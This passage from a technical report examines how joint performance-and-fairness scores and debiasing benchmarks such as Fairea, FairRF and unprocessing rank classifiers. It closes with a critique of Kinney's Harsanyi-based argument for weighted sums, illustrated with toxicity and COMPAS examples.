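At least three conversions look reasonable. We could divide the sum by its highest possible value (2 × 207 = 414 for the swear words in the Vine data) or by the highest value in the comparison (60.2), and subtract the result from 1. Or we could use 1 / (1 + bias), as in equity-scaled AUC. The table gives the harmonic mean of F1 and each version of fairness for the Instagram-to-Vine test, with the best value in bold (own calculation).

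| Model | Highest possible bias | Highest observed bias | 1 / (1 + bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| RoBERTa | 0.77 | 0 | 0.03 |
| De-BERT | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| De-RoBERTa | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| FC-BERT | 0.58 | 0.57 | **0.31** |
| FC-RoBERTa | 0.71 | **0.63** | 0.10 |
| ID-XCB (BERT) | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| ID-XCB (RoBERTa) | **0.83** | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Each conversion ranks a different model first. Dividing by 414 puts every model's fairness between 0.85 and 0.99, so F1 largely determines the ranking. The second conversion gives plain RoBERTa a fairness of 0, and adding a more biased model would change every model's score. The third makes nearly all the fairness scores tiny, so the harmonic mean depends almost entirely on bias.

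### One example for all four scores

Two cases from the comment example in the first section allow a direct comparison of the four approaches. The first is the harmful change described there, in which the classifier wrongly flags 40 more comments with "Christian" and so closes the FPR gap between the two terms. The second is a classifier that flags nothing.

Here the Jigsaw score and equity-scaled AUC use AUCs computed from labels, and equity-scaled AUC also uses the standard deviation of the two subgroup AUCs. FATE uses accuracy and the FPR gap, with the original classifier as its baseline. The last row follows the FAB-Score but measures fairness as 1 minus the FPR gap (own calculation).

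| Score | Original classifier | 40 more wrongful flags | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw score | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Equity-scaled AUC | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| FATE | 0 | +0.95 | +0.91 |
| Harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The first two scores rank the original classifier highest, while the last two rank it lowest. The Jigsaw score falls after the extra wrongful flags because none of its AUCs improves and several get worse. This is an easier test of equity-scaled AUC than the example with 0.83 for both groups, because the change widens the difference between the subgroup AUCs. FATE and the harmonic mean count the smaller FPR gap as an improvement, but they don't reflect that the gap shrank because one group's error rate rose to match the other's.

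The table compares the four scores with the requirements from the first section.

| Score | Respects dominance | Avoids rewarding useless classifiers | Independent of arbitrary scales | Makes value judgements explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw score | Yes, across its 28 AUCs | Yes; a constant classifier gets 0.5 | Yes | Partly; the weights and exponent are public, but a group's influence depends on how far behind it is |
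| Equity-scaled AUC | On overall AUC and Δ, but not always group by group | Mostly; a constant classifier gets 0.5 | No; percentages and fractions give different rankings | No; the trade-off depends on how Δ is defined |
| FATE | On the two chosen metrics only | No; with λ at 1, a constant classifier never scores below zero | Partly; units cancel out, but the baseline matters | Partly; λ is stated, but the actual rate is λ × P_b / B_b |
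| FAB-Score | On accuracy and the fairness score only | No; a constant classifier can get 0.67 when labels are balanced | Only if both metrics have comparable scales from 0 to 1 | Partly; the equal weighting is stated, but the actual rate is (F / A)² |

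## What large comparisons of debiasing methods found

Running many debiasing methods on many tasks produces thousands of pairs of scores, and researchers need a rule for sorting them. Several large studies use the rule from *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) that a debiasing method should at least do better than damaging the original model at random.

### Fairea's baseline

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, describe the procedure in three steps:

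1. Pick a random 10% of the original model's predictions and overwrite them with the majority label, the most common label in the data. Do the same with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, then plot the performance and bias of each version and join the points into a line.
2. Place each debiased model in one of five regions, depending on how it compares with the original model and the line.
3. If the model has less bias and lower performance than the original but lies above the line, draw a vertical and a horizontal segment from it to the line. The enclosed area measures how good the trade-off is.

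In the comment example from the first section, the classifier has an accuracy of 0.88 and a gap of 0.25 between the false positive rates of the two terms. Overwriting half of its predictions with the majority label, "harmless", halves both false positive rates and therefore the gap. It also removes half of the 160 correct flags and half of the 80 wrong ones, which lowers accuracy to 0.84. The line therefore runs straight from the original classifier to one that flags nothing, with an accuracy of 0.80 and no gap. At a gap of 0.10, the accuracy on the line is 0.832 (own calculation).

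| Region | Performance | Bias | Example: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | higher | lower | 0.89, 0.20 |
| Good | lower, but above the line | lower | 0.86, 0.10 |
| Poor | lower, and not above the line | lower | 0.82, 0.10 |
| Inverted | higher | higher | 0.90, 0.30 |
| Lose-lose | lower | higher | 0.85, 0.30 |

This avoids one of the worst failures of the joint metrics in earlier sections, where a classifier that flags nothing had a better DTO than the useful classifier. Here, the classifier that flags nothing is at the end of the line and adds no area.

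Fairea works only with some metrics, because it assumes that overwriting predictions lowers both performance and bias. Chen and colleagues found that this assumption fails for the gap in overall error rates between groups, since a classifier that gives everyone the same label can still have a gap. The assumption can also fail for metrics that cover a single label, such as recall on the majority label, which rises as more predictions are overwritten with that label.

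The choice of replacement label also matters. The study's code repository, *Fairea* by maxhort, has results for overwriting with either label or with random labels. If we overwrote the comment classifier's predictions with "abusive", the line would fall to an accuracy of 0.20. A debiased model with a gap of 0.10 would then need an accuracy of only 0.47, instead of 0.83, to count as a good trade-off (own calculation).

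### The exchange rate inside the area

The area looks free of value judgements, but it contains an exchange rate. Suppose the line is straight, as it is for accuracy and the FPR gap, and rises by s points of performance for each point of bias. A model that lies v above the line is v / s away from it horizontally, so the area is a triangle:

area = v² / (2s)

All methods tested on the same original model share the same s, so the model with the largest v has the largest area. Ranking good trade-offs by area is therefore the same as ranking them by

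performance − s × bias

with s equal to the original model's lead over a constant classifier, divided by the original model's bias (own calculation). In the comment example, s is 0.08 / 0.25 = 0.32, so shrinking the gap by 0.10 is worth 0.032 of accuracy.

An advantage of this rate is that if a researcher divides FPED by the number of terms, s grows by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. But the data and the original model determine the rate, regardless of how much anyone thinks bias matters. Using the demographic parity gap as the bias metric, we can estimate the rate from the logistic regression results in *FairRF* and the majority-label shares that Chen and colleagues report (own calculation).

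| Data | Accuracy | Accuracy of a constant classifier | Gap | s | Accuracy a method may lose by halving the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers, by age | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.201 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.673 | 0.545 | 0.182 | 0.70 | 0.064 |

Fairea allows a method to lose about five times as much accuracy on COMPAS as on the bank data for halving a similar gap. The COMPAS gap is between races in predictions of reoffending, and the bank gap is between ages in predictions of who will open a savings deposit. It's hard to see why the accuracy a method may lose to reduce either gap should depend on how common the majority label is.

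A model can also beat the line and still be a bad classifier. Random overwriting ignores which comments cause the gap, so even a slightly more targeted method can easily beat it. Suppose a developer cancels a random five sixths of the flags on comments with "gay" and changes nothing else. This removes 40 wrongful flags and 30 correct ones. The FPR for "gay" falls from 0.30 to 0.05, the same as for "Christian", and accuracy rises from 0.88 to 0.89. This counts as a win-win under Fairea, but the classifier now catches only 15% of the abusive comments that contain "gay", down from 90% (own calculation). Measuring the gap in true positive rates as well would reveal the problem.

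### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

In the original study, Hort and colleagues tested 12 debiasing methods and found poor results in 49% of cases. In 34% of cases the method lowered accuracy and increased bias, and in another 15% it gave a worse trade-off than random overwriting did.

Chen and colleagues extended the comparison to 17 methods, counting variants as separate methods if they target different bias metrics. They trained seven types of model on eight tasks, drawn from five tabular datasets with one or two sensitive attributes each. They ran each combination 50 times and measured 11 performance metrics and four bias metrics.

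Debiasing significantly lowered performance in 53% of the combinations on average (42% to 66%, depending on the metric), but significantly lowered bias in only 46%. The demographic parity gap fell in 59% of combinations, the gap in true positive rates in 52%, the average odds gap (the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates) in 50%, and the gap in overall error rates in 24%.

LFR, which changes how the data represent people to hide information about their groups, significantly lowered bias in 71% of cases, more often than any other method. But it also caused a large fall in performance in 89% of cases, which shows why a performance check is necessary. Its average rank among the 17 methods was 2 or 3 on three of the bias metrics and 15 on the gap in overall error rates. A classifier that gives nearly everyone the same prediction would produce this pattern, although the averages don't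 prove that LFR led to such classifiers.

For the Fairea comparison, Chen and colleagues dropped the gap in overall error rates and kept five performance metrics, leaving 15 pairs of performance and fairness metrics. Across all pairs, 25% of cases were lose-lose. The share of win-win or good results was 42% for accuracy paired with the average odds gap, and 59% for macro recall (the average recall of the two labels) paired with the demographic parity gap. Chen and colleagues also give the difference between these two shares as 12 points, which would make the second figure 54%.

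The choice of pair affected some individual methods much more. Reject option classification (ROC) changes low-confidence predictions in favour of the unprivileged group. The table gives the share of lose-lose results for two of its variants.

| ROC variant | Demographic parity gap and accuracy | Average odds gap and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Targets demographic parity | 1.3% | 22.6% |
| Targets average odds | 32.0% | 17.3% |

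Each variant looks better on the metric it targets. A study with only one of these pairs would reach a confident and possibly wrong conclusion about which variant is safer.

An average over all 15 pairs still depends on which metrics were chosen. Changes in the average odds gap had a correlation of 0.91 with changes in the true positive rate gap, and changes in macro F1 had a correlation of 0.96 with changes in MCC. The average therefore counts nearly the same thing twice in each case, and it leaves out any kind of harm that no metric covers.

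### Two winners from the same results

Reweighing, which gives some training examples more weight so that group and label are no longer related, had the largest share of win-win or good results, at 77% of cases (27% win-win and 50% good). A variant of calibrated equalised odds had the smallest share, at 13%, and was lose-lose in 68% of cases.

Chen and colleagues then counted how often each method gave the best trade-off for a particular task, model and pair of metrics. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training examples and then tunes the model for performance and fairness together, came first most often, in 30% of cases. Reweighing came first in only 13%, which is consistent with the first count because it usually gave an acceptable result but less often the best one. The first count is more useful to a developer who can test only one method, and the second to one who can test all 17.

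The second count has a weakness, though, because it ranks every win-win result above every good one, followed by poor, inverted and lose-lose results, and uses the area only to compare good results. Suppose one method improves the comment classifier's accuracy from 0.88 to 0.881 and its gap from 0.25 to 0.249, while another lowers accuracy to 0.879 but cuts the gap to 0.01. The rule ranks the first method higher, although hardly anyone running a website would choose it. A classifier that flags nothing counts as poor, so it ranks above one that raises accuracy to 0.95 but widens the gap from 0.25 to 0.26 (own calculation).

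The rule also produces many ties because it doesn't rank win-win results against each other. The methods' shares of first places add up to about 230%, so an average of 2.3 methods shared first place (own calculation).

Results also varied between tasks. Optimised pre-processing, which transforms both features and labels, came first in 77% of cases on COMPAS with sex as the sensitive attribute, but never came first on four of the other five tasks where Chen and colleagues could run it. They also found worse trade-offs on datasets where one label was much more common, and the worst on the bank data. The bank data may be harder to debias, but the baseline could also partly explain the result, because methods have little room to beat it when a constant classifier is already so accurate.

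### Later comparisons

*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) tests Correlation Tuning (CoT) with the same baseline and 15 pairs. This method changes the recorded group of some privileged-group members with a favourable label in the training data. One version, CoT-Phi, calculates how many records to change so that group and label are uncorrelated, while the other, CoT-Opt, searches for the best number.

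Across ten tasks and six types of model, CoT-Opt had win-win or good results in 79.9% of cases and CoT-Phi in 79.2%. The best existing method in the comparison, MirrorFair, had 76.7%, and LTDD, which repairs biased features in the training data, had 61.9%. The study did not include reweighing, which had reached 77% in Chen and colleagues' tests. Those tests used different tasks and models, so the results don't show whether reweighing or the newer methods are better, but they make it doubtful that the newer methods are much better.

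CoT-Opt's search minimises an unweighted sum:

(1 − F1) + (1 − accuracy) + demographic parity gap + average odds gap + true positive rate gap

This is itself a joint metric, which treats one point of F1 as equal to one point of any of the gaps. It counts the true positive rate gap twice, once alone and once as half of the average odds gap. When both gaps favour the same group, the true positive rate gap therefore has three times the weight of the false positive rate gap (own calculation). The evaluation also uses these metrics, which could give CoT-Opt an advantage, but probably a small one, because CoT-Phi does almost as well without the search.

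The same study measured how debiasing for one sensitive attribute, such as sex, affects bias for another, such as race. Fair-SMOTE, which adds synthetic training examples, reduced the average odds gap for the chosen attribute by 12.9% but increased it for the other by 92.7%. CoT-Opt reduced the gap for the chosen attribute by 58.1% and left the other gap almost unchanged. A Fairea plot for the chosen attribute alone would not show the increase that Fair-SMOTE caused for the other.

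*FairRF* (2026) pools the models from all methods, finds the Pareto front for each pair of metrics and counts how many places on it each method holds, without using a baseline or an area. The leading method depended on the bias metric. Reweighing with logistic regression led for the demographic parity gap, and equalised odds post-processing with random forests led for the average odds gap, which is close to what that method minimises.

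Counting a method's models on the front avoids setting an exchange rate between performance and fairness, but it favors methods that return many models. *FairRF* proposes a search that returns a set of trade-offs in each run, while reweighing returns one model. A method with ten almost identical models on the front would score ten times as high as a method with a single model that nearly every user prefers.

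### Comparing methods at the same tolerance

Random overwriting is a weak baseline for a debiasing method. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2024) compare methods with a much stronger baseline, the post-processing method that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. They identify two common errors in earlier comparisons. The first is starting from different underlying models, so that a method can perform better because it uses a better classifier. The second is comparing models that meet a fairness requirement to different degrees.

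Suppose a plain model has an accuracy of 0.85 and an equalised odds gap of 0.20, and a debiased model has 0.82 and 0.05. Neither model is better on both measures. We can adjust the plain model's decisions for each group until its gap is also 0.05. If its accuracy is then 0.83, it is more accurate than the debiased model at the same gap, and we can compare them without deciding how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth.

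Unprocessing is the reverse adjustment. It takes a debiased model and chooses the decision rule for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are. In the example, the debiased model might return to an accuracy of only 0.84, which would mean its underlying scores are weaker than the plain model's. After unprocessing, a researcher can post-process both models to the same tolerance, whatever its level, and compare them.

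Cruz and Hardt evaluated thousands of models on several tabular datasets. They found that post-processing, which adjusts an accurate model's decisions after training, gave trade-offs between accuracy and fairness at least as good as those of every other method they could feasibly test, including methods that build fairness into the training.

This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results, in which equalised odds post-processing came first in only 4% of cases. The implementation probably explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues used IBM's AIF360 software library. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) point out in *No evaluation without fair representation* that its version of the method works with predicted labels rather than probabilities. It therefore has to choose at random which predictions to change, whereas a version that uses probabilities can change the least certain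 ones. Cruz and Hardt also allowed different tolerances for the gap between groups, while the standard method aims for no gap, which can greatly reduce accuracy.

Their finding has practical limits. Post-processing requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. A comment filter can easily check whether a comment contains a certain word, but a lender may be forbidden to treat applicants differently by race. And if two methods' trade-off curves cross, their ranking still depends on the tolerance.

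### Do the rankings hold up?

Which method has the best trade-off can also depend on the training settings. In an earlier benchmark called FFB, it was HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence between predictions and groups. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reran FFB's seven debiasing methods on seven tabular datasets, using seven combinations of training settings instead of FFB's one. The combinations varied in network size, learning rate and batch size (how many examples the model processes at once).

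On the Adult census data, HSIC did best with FFB's settings, but two other methods matched or beat it under other settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to train properly, and two forms of adversarial training that had been unremarkable scored well on fairness.

HSIC was also weaker on the two small datasets, COMPAS and German credit. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that this is because HSIC estimates dependence by comparing pairs of examples within a batch, and small datasets usually call for small batches. A batch of 32 examples contains only 496 pairs, compared with about 524,000 in a batch of 1,024 (own calculation). Most of FFB's datasets were large, so its average over datasets hid this weakness.

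When Ganesh and colleagues kept only each method's Pareto front over all the settings, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German credit. They judged this from plots and did not test how often the rankings changed, so "competitive" has no precise meaning. The result still casts some doubt on the high failure rates in Chen and colleagues' study, which compared single versions of methods rather than their tuned trade-off curves.

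If tuned methods perform about equally well, other differences matter more. On a large census dataset, HSIC took about 10 minutes to train and DiffDP, which directly penalises the demographic parity gap, took under 7. Methods also differ in how arbitrary their decisions are. Ganesh and colleagues measured the share of people whose prediction changed between models of similar accuracy. On the Adult data, this share was 17% without debiasing, 30% with DiffDP and 47% with adversarial debiasing. A joint metric could give all of these models nearly the same score even though their predictions differ for a large part of the population.

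Even with fixed settings, a different split into training and test data can change the result. *FairRF* reports averages and standard deviations over 20 splits, which allow a rough estimate of how often a single split would be misleading. The table compares the demographic parity gap of the paper's debiasing method with that of ordinary logistic regression. The last column is this report's own calculation, which assumes that the gaps vary independently and follow a normal distribution.

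| Data | *FairRF* method | Logistic regression | Chance that one split reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by race (45,222 people) | 0.073 ± 0.005 | 0.099 ± 0.007 | about 0.1% |
| German credit, by sex (1,000 people) | 0.046 ± 0.030 | 0.102 ± 0.059 | about 20% |

On the German data, the debiased model's average gap is less than half as large, but one split in five could show it with the larger gap. That chance may be higher for a single debiased model, because the *FairRF* figures average over all the models on its front and so probably vary less than one model's would. With only about 300 people in the test set, a study that uses one split provides little evidence about which method is less biased.

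### When the labels themselves are biased

All of these comparisons measure performance against the labels in the dataset. If those labels are biased, a classifier that corrects the bias will appear to make mistakes.

Suppose a lender has two groups of 100 applicants, and 50 people in each group would repay a loan. The historical labels wrongly mark 20 of the second group's applicants who would repay as bad risks. We can compare a classifier that reproduces these labels with one that always predicts correctly who would repay (own calculation).

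| Classifier | Accuracy on historical labels | Accuracy on correct labels | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the historical labels | 100% | 90% | 0.20 |
| Always right | 90% | 100% | 0 |

Measured against the correct labels, the second classifier is better on both accuracy and the gap between groups, so there is no trade-off. Closing the gap seems to lose ten points of accuracy only when accuracy is measured against the historical labels. Those labels also make equalised odds misleading. According to them, the second classifier wrongly accepts 20 of the 70 "bad risks" in the second group and none in the first, so it looks biased even though it is perfect.

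Legast and colleagues tested this objection with data on students. They chose datasets in which the pass rates of men and women differed by less than 6 percentage points and treated the recorded results as fair. They then added bias to the training data and evaluated each model on both the original and biased test data. To create biased labels, they subtracted a penalty from the scores of the disadvantaged group, added random noise and recalculated who had passed.

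On a set of 7,040 online students, two variants of ROC gave the best results on the original labels but seemed to do badly on both accuracy and equalised odds on the biased labels. Equalised odds post-processing, removing the sensitive attribute, and "massaging", which changes some training labels, all looked good on the biased labels but lost a great deal of accuracy on the original ones.

The best method also depended on how the bias had entered the data. In another experiment, Legast and colleagues left the labels unchanged but removed successful members of the disadvantaged group and unsuccessful members of the other. Reweighing now improved both fairness and accuracy on the original test data. The ROC variant that targets demographic parity, one of the two best methods for biased labels, introduced bias against the privileged group by closing a gap that existed only because of the removals.

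The demographic parity gap was the same on both versions of the test data when the labels were biased, because it doesn't use the true labels. But it too was distorted when people were missing from the data, so a researcher who doesn't know how a dataset became biased can't rely on switching metrics to avoid the problem.

Other evidence supports this but is scarce. ABCFair, a 2024 benchmark by Defrance and colleagues, includes a student dataset to which Lenders and Calders had added a biased version of the real labels. Legast and colleagues report that some debiasing methods that performed well on the biased labels did worse on the fairer ones. Few datasets have both kinds of label, so most of ABCFair's experiments use traditional datasets. The studies by Hort and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues have only one kind of label, so some methods they place in the "poor" or "lose-lose" regions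 might look better if the correct labels were known.

Correct labels would not remove every trade-off, however. Undoing the bias added to the student datasets improved both fairness and accuracy because the groups' original pass rates were nearly equal. But if 28% of the comments about one group are toxic and 8% of those about another group of the same size, a classifier that flags both at the same rate must misclassify at least 10% of all the comments (own calculation). Even equalised odds, which a perfect classifier satisfies, may require a classifier with imperfect information to give up some accuracy.

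## The argument that the right score is a weighted sum

The joint metrics in the earlier sections differ in form as well as in their weights. DTO is a distance, a single model's hypervolume is a product and the FAB-Score is a harmonic mean. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that anyone who cares about both accuracy and fairness, and who accepts a few principles of rational choice, should use one form, a weighted sum of the utilities assigned to each measure. The argument does not determine the weights.

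### From people to measures

Kinney applies a theorem about societies that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, and so does an observer who judges for society as a whole. If the observer is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone else is, then the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the people's utilities, plus a constant. Harsanyi repeatedly used this result to justify utilitarianism, according to *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994).

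Kinney replaces the people with measures of accuracy and fairness. For each measure, we imagine an evaluator who cares about nothing else. The argument then has three premises:

- Each evaluator has a utility function that rises as the measure improves.
- The evaluators and the overall score rank lotteries by expected utility. A lottery is any uncertain result, such as the scores a classifier will get on a platform where nobody has tried it.
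- If every evaluator is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall score must rate them equally.

The utility function describes an evaluator's attitude to risk. Suppose a developer who looks only at the FPR gap is indifferent between a guaranteed gap of 0.10 and a coin toss between no gap and a gap of 0.14. The utility −gap² fits this attitude, because half of 0.14² is about 0.10². A developer with the utility −gap would be indifferent between the same coin toss and a guaranteed gap of 0.07 (own calculation).

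### Why indifference leads to a sum

The proof is short for two measures. Let a be the utility of a classifier's accuracy and f the utility of its fairness, both between 0 and 1, and let O(a, f) be the overall score.

1. Compare an equal chance of (a, f) or (0, 0) with an equal chance of (a, 0) or (0, f). Both lotteries have an expected accuracy utility of a/2 and an expected fairness utility of f/2, so both evaluators are indifferent. The overall score must therefore satisfy O(a, f) + O(0, 0) = O(a, 0) + O(0, f).
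2. Compare a certain (a, 0) with a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise. Both evaluators are again indifferent, so O(a, 0) = a × O(1, 0) + (1 − a) × O(0, 0). The same reasoning applies to f.

Combining the two steps gives

O(a, f) = O(0, 0) + w₁a + w₂f

where w₁ is O(1, 0) − O(0, 0) and w₂ is O(0, 1) − O(0, 0).

This version assumes that every combination of a and f is possible, but a perfectly accurate classifier cannot have a gap in error rates, because it makes no errors. *A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995) gives a geometric proof that doesn't need this assumption. Kinney sketches a proof by contradiction. If the overall score were not a weighted sum, some two lotteries would have equal expected utilities on every measure but different overall scores, which the third premise forbids.

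### A sum of utilities is not a sum of metrics

The theorem permits many scores other than performance minus a multiple of bias. In the section on constraint weights, no weighted sum of error and bias selected the compromise model, which had 0.26 of each. If error and bias are squared and weighted equally, the compromise model is selected because it has the lowest score, 0.135, compared with 0.17 for each of the two more extreme models. It is still selected if the weight on squared bias is between 0.62 and 1.60 times the weight on squared error (own calculation).

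In fact, most of the joint metrics described so far already fit the theorem when they rank single models with known scores (own calculation).

| Joint metric | Ranks models in the same order as |
|---|---|
| DTO from (1, 1) | −(1 − performance)² − (1 − fairness)² |
| FAB-Score | −1/accuracy − 1/fairness |
| Equity-scaled AUC | log(AUC) − log(1 + Δ) |
| Hypervolume of one model, with reference point (r₁, r₂) | log(performance − r₁) + log(fairness − r₂) |
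| FATE with a fixed baseline | performance − constant × bias |

When two of these metrics rank a pair of classifiers differently, the theorem therefore can't show which ranking is right. It does exclude some scores, such as the lower of performance and fairness. If performance is 0.5, raising fairness from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't change that score, but if performance is 0.9, the same change raises it by 0.4. In a sum, the change would have the same effect in both cases.

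*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves 2017) describes an objection by Amartya Sen and John Weymark that Harsanyi never connected utilities of this kind with well-being. The same objection applies to classifiers, because a developer's attitude to a coin toss between two FPR gaps need not reflect how much harm each gap does.

### Does indifference on every measure settle the matter?

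The third premise is the most controversial. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue against the closely related principle that we should choose an option if it has the highest expected utility for everyone.

In Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. One medicine leaves both with considerably impaired vision, which has a utility of 0.8. The other gives one child excellent vision, with a utility of 1, and leaves the other severely impaired, with a utility of 0.65. Each child has an equal chance of the better result, so the second medicine has an expected utility of 0.825 for each. But Teresa gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. If she knew which child would do badly, she would choose the first medicine, whichever child it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude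 that she should choose it even though she doesn't know.

Lowering 0.65 to 0.60 turns this example into a case against Kinney's premise. Each child then has an expected utility of 0.8 with either medicine, but Teresa still has reason to prefer the first.

Kinney concedes that the objection is powerful when the utilities represent the well-being of real people, because a gain for one person does not make up for another's loss. But the evaluators of accuracy and fairness are imaginary, so letting one of them do badly does not wrong it.

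This reply answers any complaint Bill might have, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument is also about consistency. Suppose classifier X has utilities of 0.8 for both accuracy and fairness. Classifier Y will have a utility of 1 for one measure and 0.6 for the other, and the platform determines which measure gets the 1. A developer who likes balanced results would prefer X on either platform, and so has a good reason to prefer it before knowing the platform. Under the third premise, the developer must be indifferent between X and Y. The premise therefore rules out a preference for balance between the utilities from the start, yet whether to prefer balance is much of what people disagree about when they choose between a sum and some other score.

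Measures can also stand for real people. Suppose the two measures are the false positive rates of two groups, and each evaluator's utility falls linearly as the rate rises. One classifier has a rate of 0.10 for both groups. Another will have a rate of 0.02 for one group and 0.18 for the other, and each group is equally likely to get the higher rate. Both evaluators are indifferent between the classifiers because each expects a rate of 0.10, although the second classifier is certain to treat one group much worse. Adding the gap between the two rates as a third measure solves the problem, because its evaluator prefers the first classifier. The plausibility of the premise therefore depends on how complete the list of measures is.

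### Interactions between measures

A developer might think that fairness matters little in a classifier that barely works. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, a paper from 1971, derives general formulas that include the weighted sum as a special case. For two measures, the usual formula is

O(a, f) = w₁a + w₂f + k × a × f

If k is positive, fairness is worth more in an accurate classifier. We can test whether a developer has this preference by offering a choice between two lotteries. The first gives an equal chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0), and the second gives an equal chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). A developer with a positive k prefers the first, which has a higher expected score by k/2, because it offers a chance of a classifier that is both accurate and fair. A weighted sum rates the two lotteries equally.

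Kinney leaves interactions out to keep the explanation simple and correctly notes that the theorem also holds for utilities that depend on several measures at once. But this leaves the conclusion with almost no content. If any function of the measures can be a term in the sum, a developer's complete judgement can be the only term, with a weight of 1, and every possible score is then a weighted sum.

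### Which weights are positive?

Kinney's premises allow a weight to be zero or negative. The score "accuracy utility minus fairness utility" would reward bias, but it satisfies the premises because two lotteries with equal expected utilities on both measures also have the same expected difference. A score that ignores fairness satisfies them too, so Kinney goes too far in writing that the third premise ensures equal consideration for all interests.

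In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato gives the further conditions that determine the signs of the weights. If the overall score must rate one lottery at least as high as another whenever every evaluator does, no weight is negative. If it must also rate the first lottery strictly higher whenever, in addition, at least one evaluator does, every weight is positive. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies Harsanyi's theorem to machine learning, likewise adds an axiom to get positive weights. Anyone who wants both accuracy and fairness would find these conditions hard to reject.

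Kinney also considers replacing the third premise with weak Pareto, the principle that if every evaluator strictly prefers one lottery to another, the overall score must rank it higher. Kinney accepts that the score then need not be a weighted sum, citing a 1993 result by Weymark.

Kinney may be conceding too much here. De Meyer and Mongin prove that weak Pareto does lead to a weighted sum, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight, as long as all the evaluators strictly agree about some pair of lotteries. They add that Weymark's results were identical. Classifiers easily meet this condition, since an accurate one with a small gap beats an inaccurate one with a large gap on every measure. In De Meyer and Mongin's counterexample, two measures are exact opposites, so the evaluators never agree and weak Pareto never applies. The overall score could then depend on something else,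 such as running costs.

The case for a sum therefore doesn't depend on indifference alone. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's objection also applies to weak Pareto, because in their original example the second medicine has a strictly higher expected utility for both children.

### COMPAS and the choice of utility function

Kinney applies the theorem to COMPAS, the algorithm behind the criminal records used in several earlier comparisons. The data contain 7,212 predictions from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS rates each defendant's risk of reoffending from 0 to 10, and Kinney converts each rating into a probability, so a 7 becomes 70%.

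All three of Kinney's measures are zero at best and negative otherwise. The Brier score penalises squared differences between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The equal opportunity score is minus the gap in false negative rates, which were nearly 44% for Black defendants and 29% for others. Kinney appears to use "positive" to mean not reoffending, so the false negatives are people who were predicted to reoffend but did not.

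Kinney first uses the reciprocal of each score's absolute value as its utility, such as 1/0.145 = 6.90, and then replaces the fairness utility with its logarithm. I calculated the last row.

| Measure | Score | Reciprocal utilities | With a logarithm for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −0.459 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Log | −0.740 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Equal opportunity | −0.145 | 6.90 | 1.93 |
| Overall, with equal weights | | 3.48 | 1.82 |

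With reciprocal utilities, someone who cares only about fairness gives COMPAS its highest rating. Kinney finds this strange, because an audit by Angwin and colleagues had found significant unfairness to Black defendants. One can either accept that COMPAS is even more inaccurate than it is unfair, or choose a utility function that punishes unfairness more strongly. Kinney uses the logarithm to do the latter, and then someone who cares only about the Brier score gives COMPAS its highest rating.

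But utilities from different evaluators have no common scale. Subtracting 5 from every fairness utility would lower COMPAS's from 6.90 to 1.90, below its Brier utility, without changing how the fairness evaluator ranks any two algorithms. Kinney warns against reading much into the score of a single algorithm and recommends comparing algorithms with fixed weights. The COMPAS example instead varies the weights for one algorithm.

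A comparison with a second algorithm is more informative. Suppose the second algorithm has a better Brier score (−0.42) and a worse equal opportunity score (−0.20). Leaving out the log score, we calculate how much of the total weight the Brier score needs for the second algorithm to have the higher weighted sum.

| Utility functions | Weight on the Brier score needed for the rival to win |
|---|---|
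| Raw scores | more than 59% |
| Reciprocals for both | more than 90% |
| Reciprocal for Brier, logarithm for fairness | more than 61% |

With three quarters of the weight on the Brier score, COMPAS scores higher under the reciprocals, but its rival scores higher under the logarithm. The logarithm therefore does the opposite of what was intended, making the less fair algorithm easier to justify. It lowers COMPAS's fairness utility, but it also makes that utility less sensitive to changes in the gap. At a gap of 0.145, a small reduction in the gap raises the reciprocal utility about seven times as much as the logarithmic one.

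A more serious problem with the reciprocal is that it grows without limit as the gap approaches zero. Kinney has to assume that no measure ever reaches zero, but an algorithm that gives everyone a 50% risk has no gap. A nearly constant algorithm with a gap of 0.001 would have a fairness utility of 1,000, and it would score higher than COMPAS even if fairness had only a thousandth of the weight.

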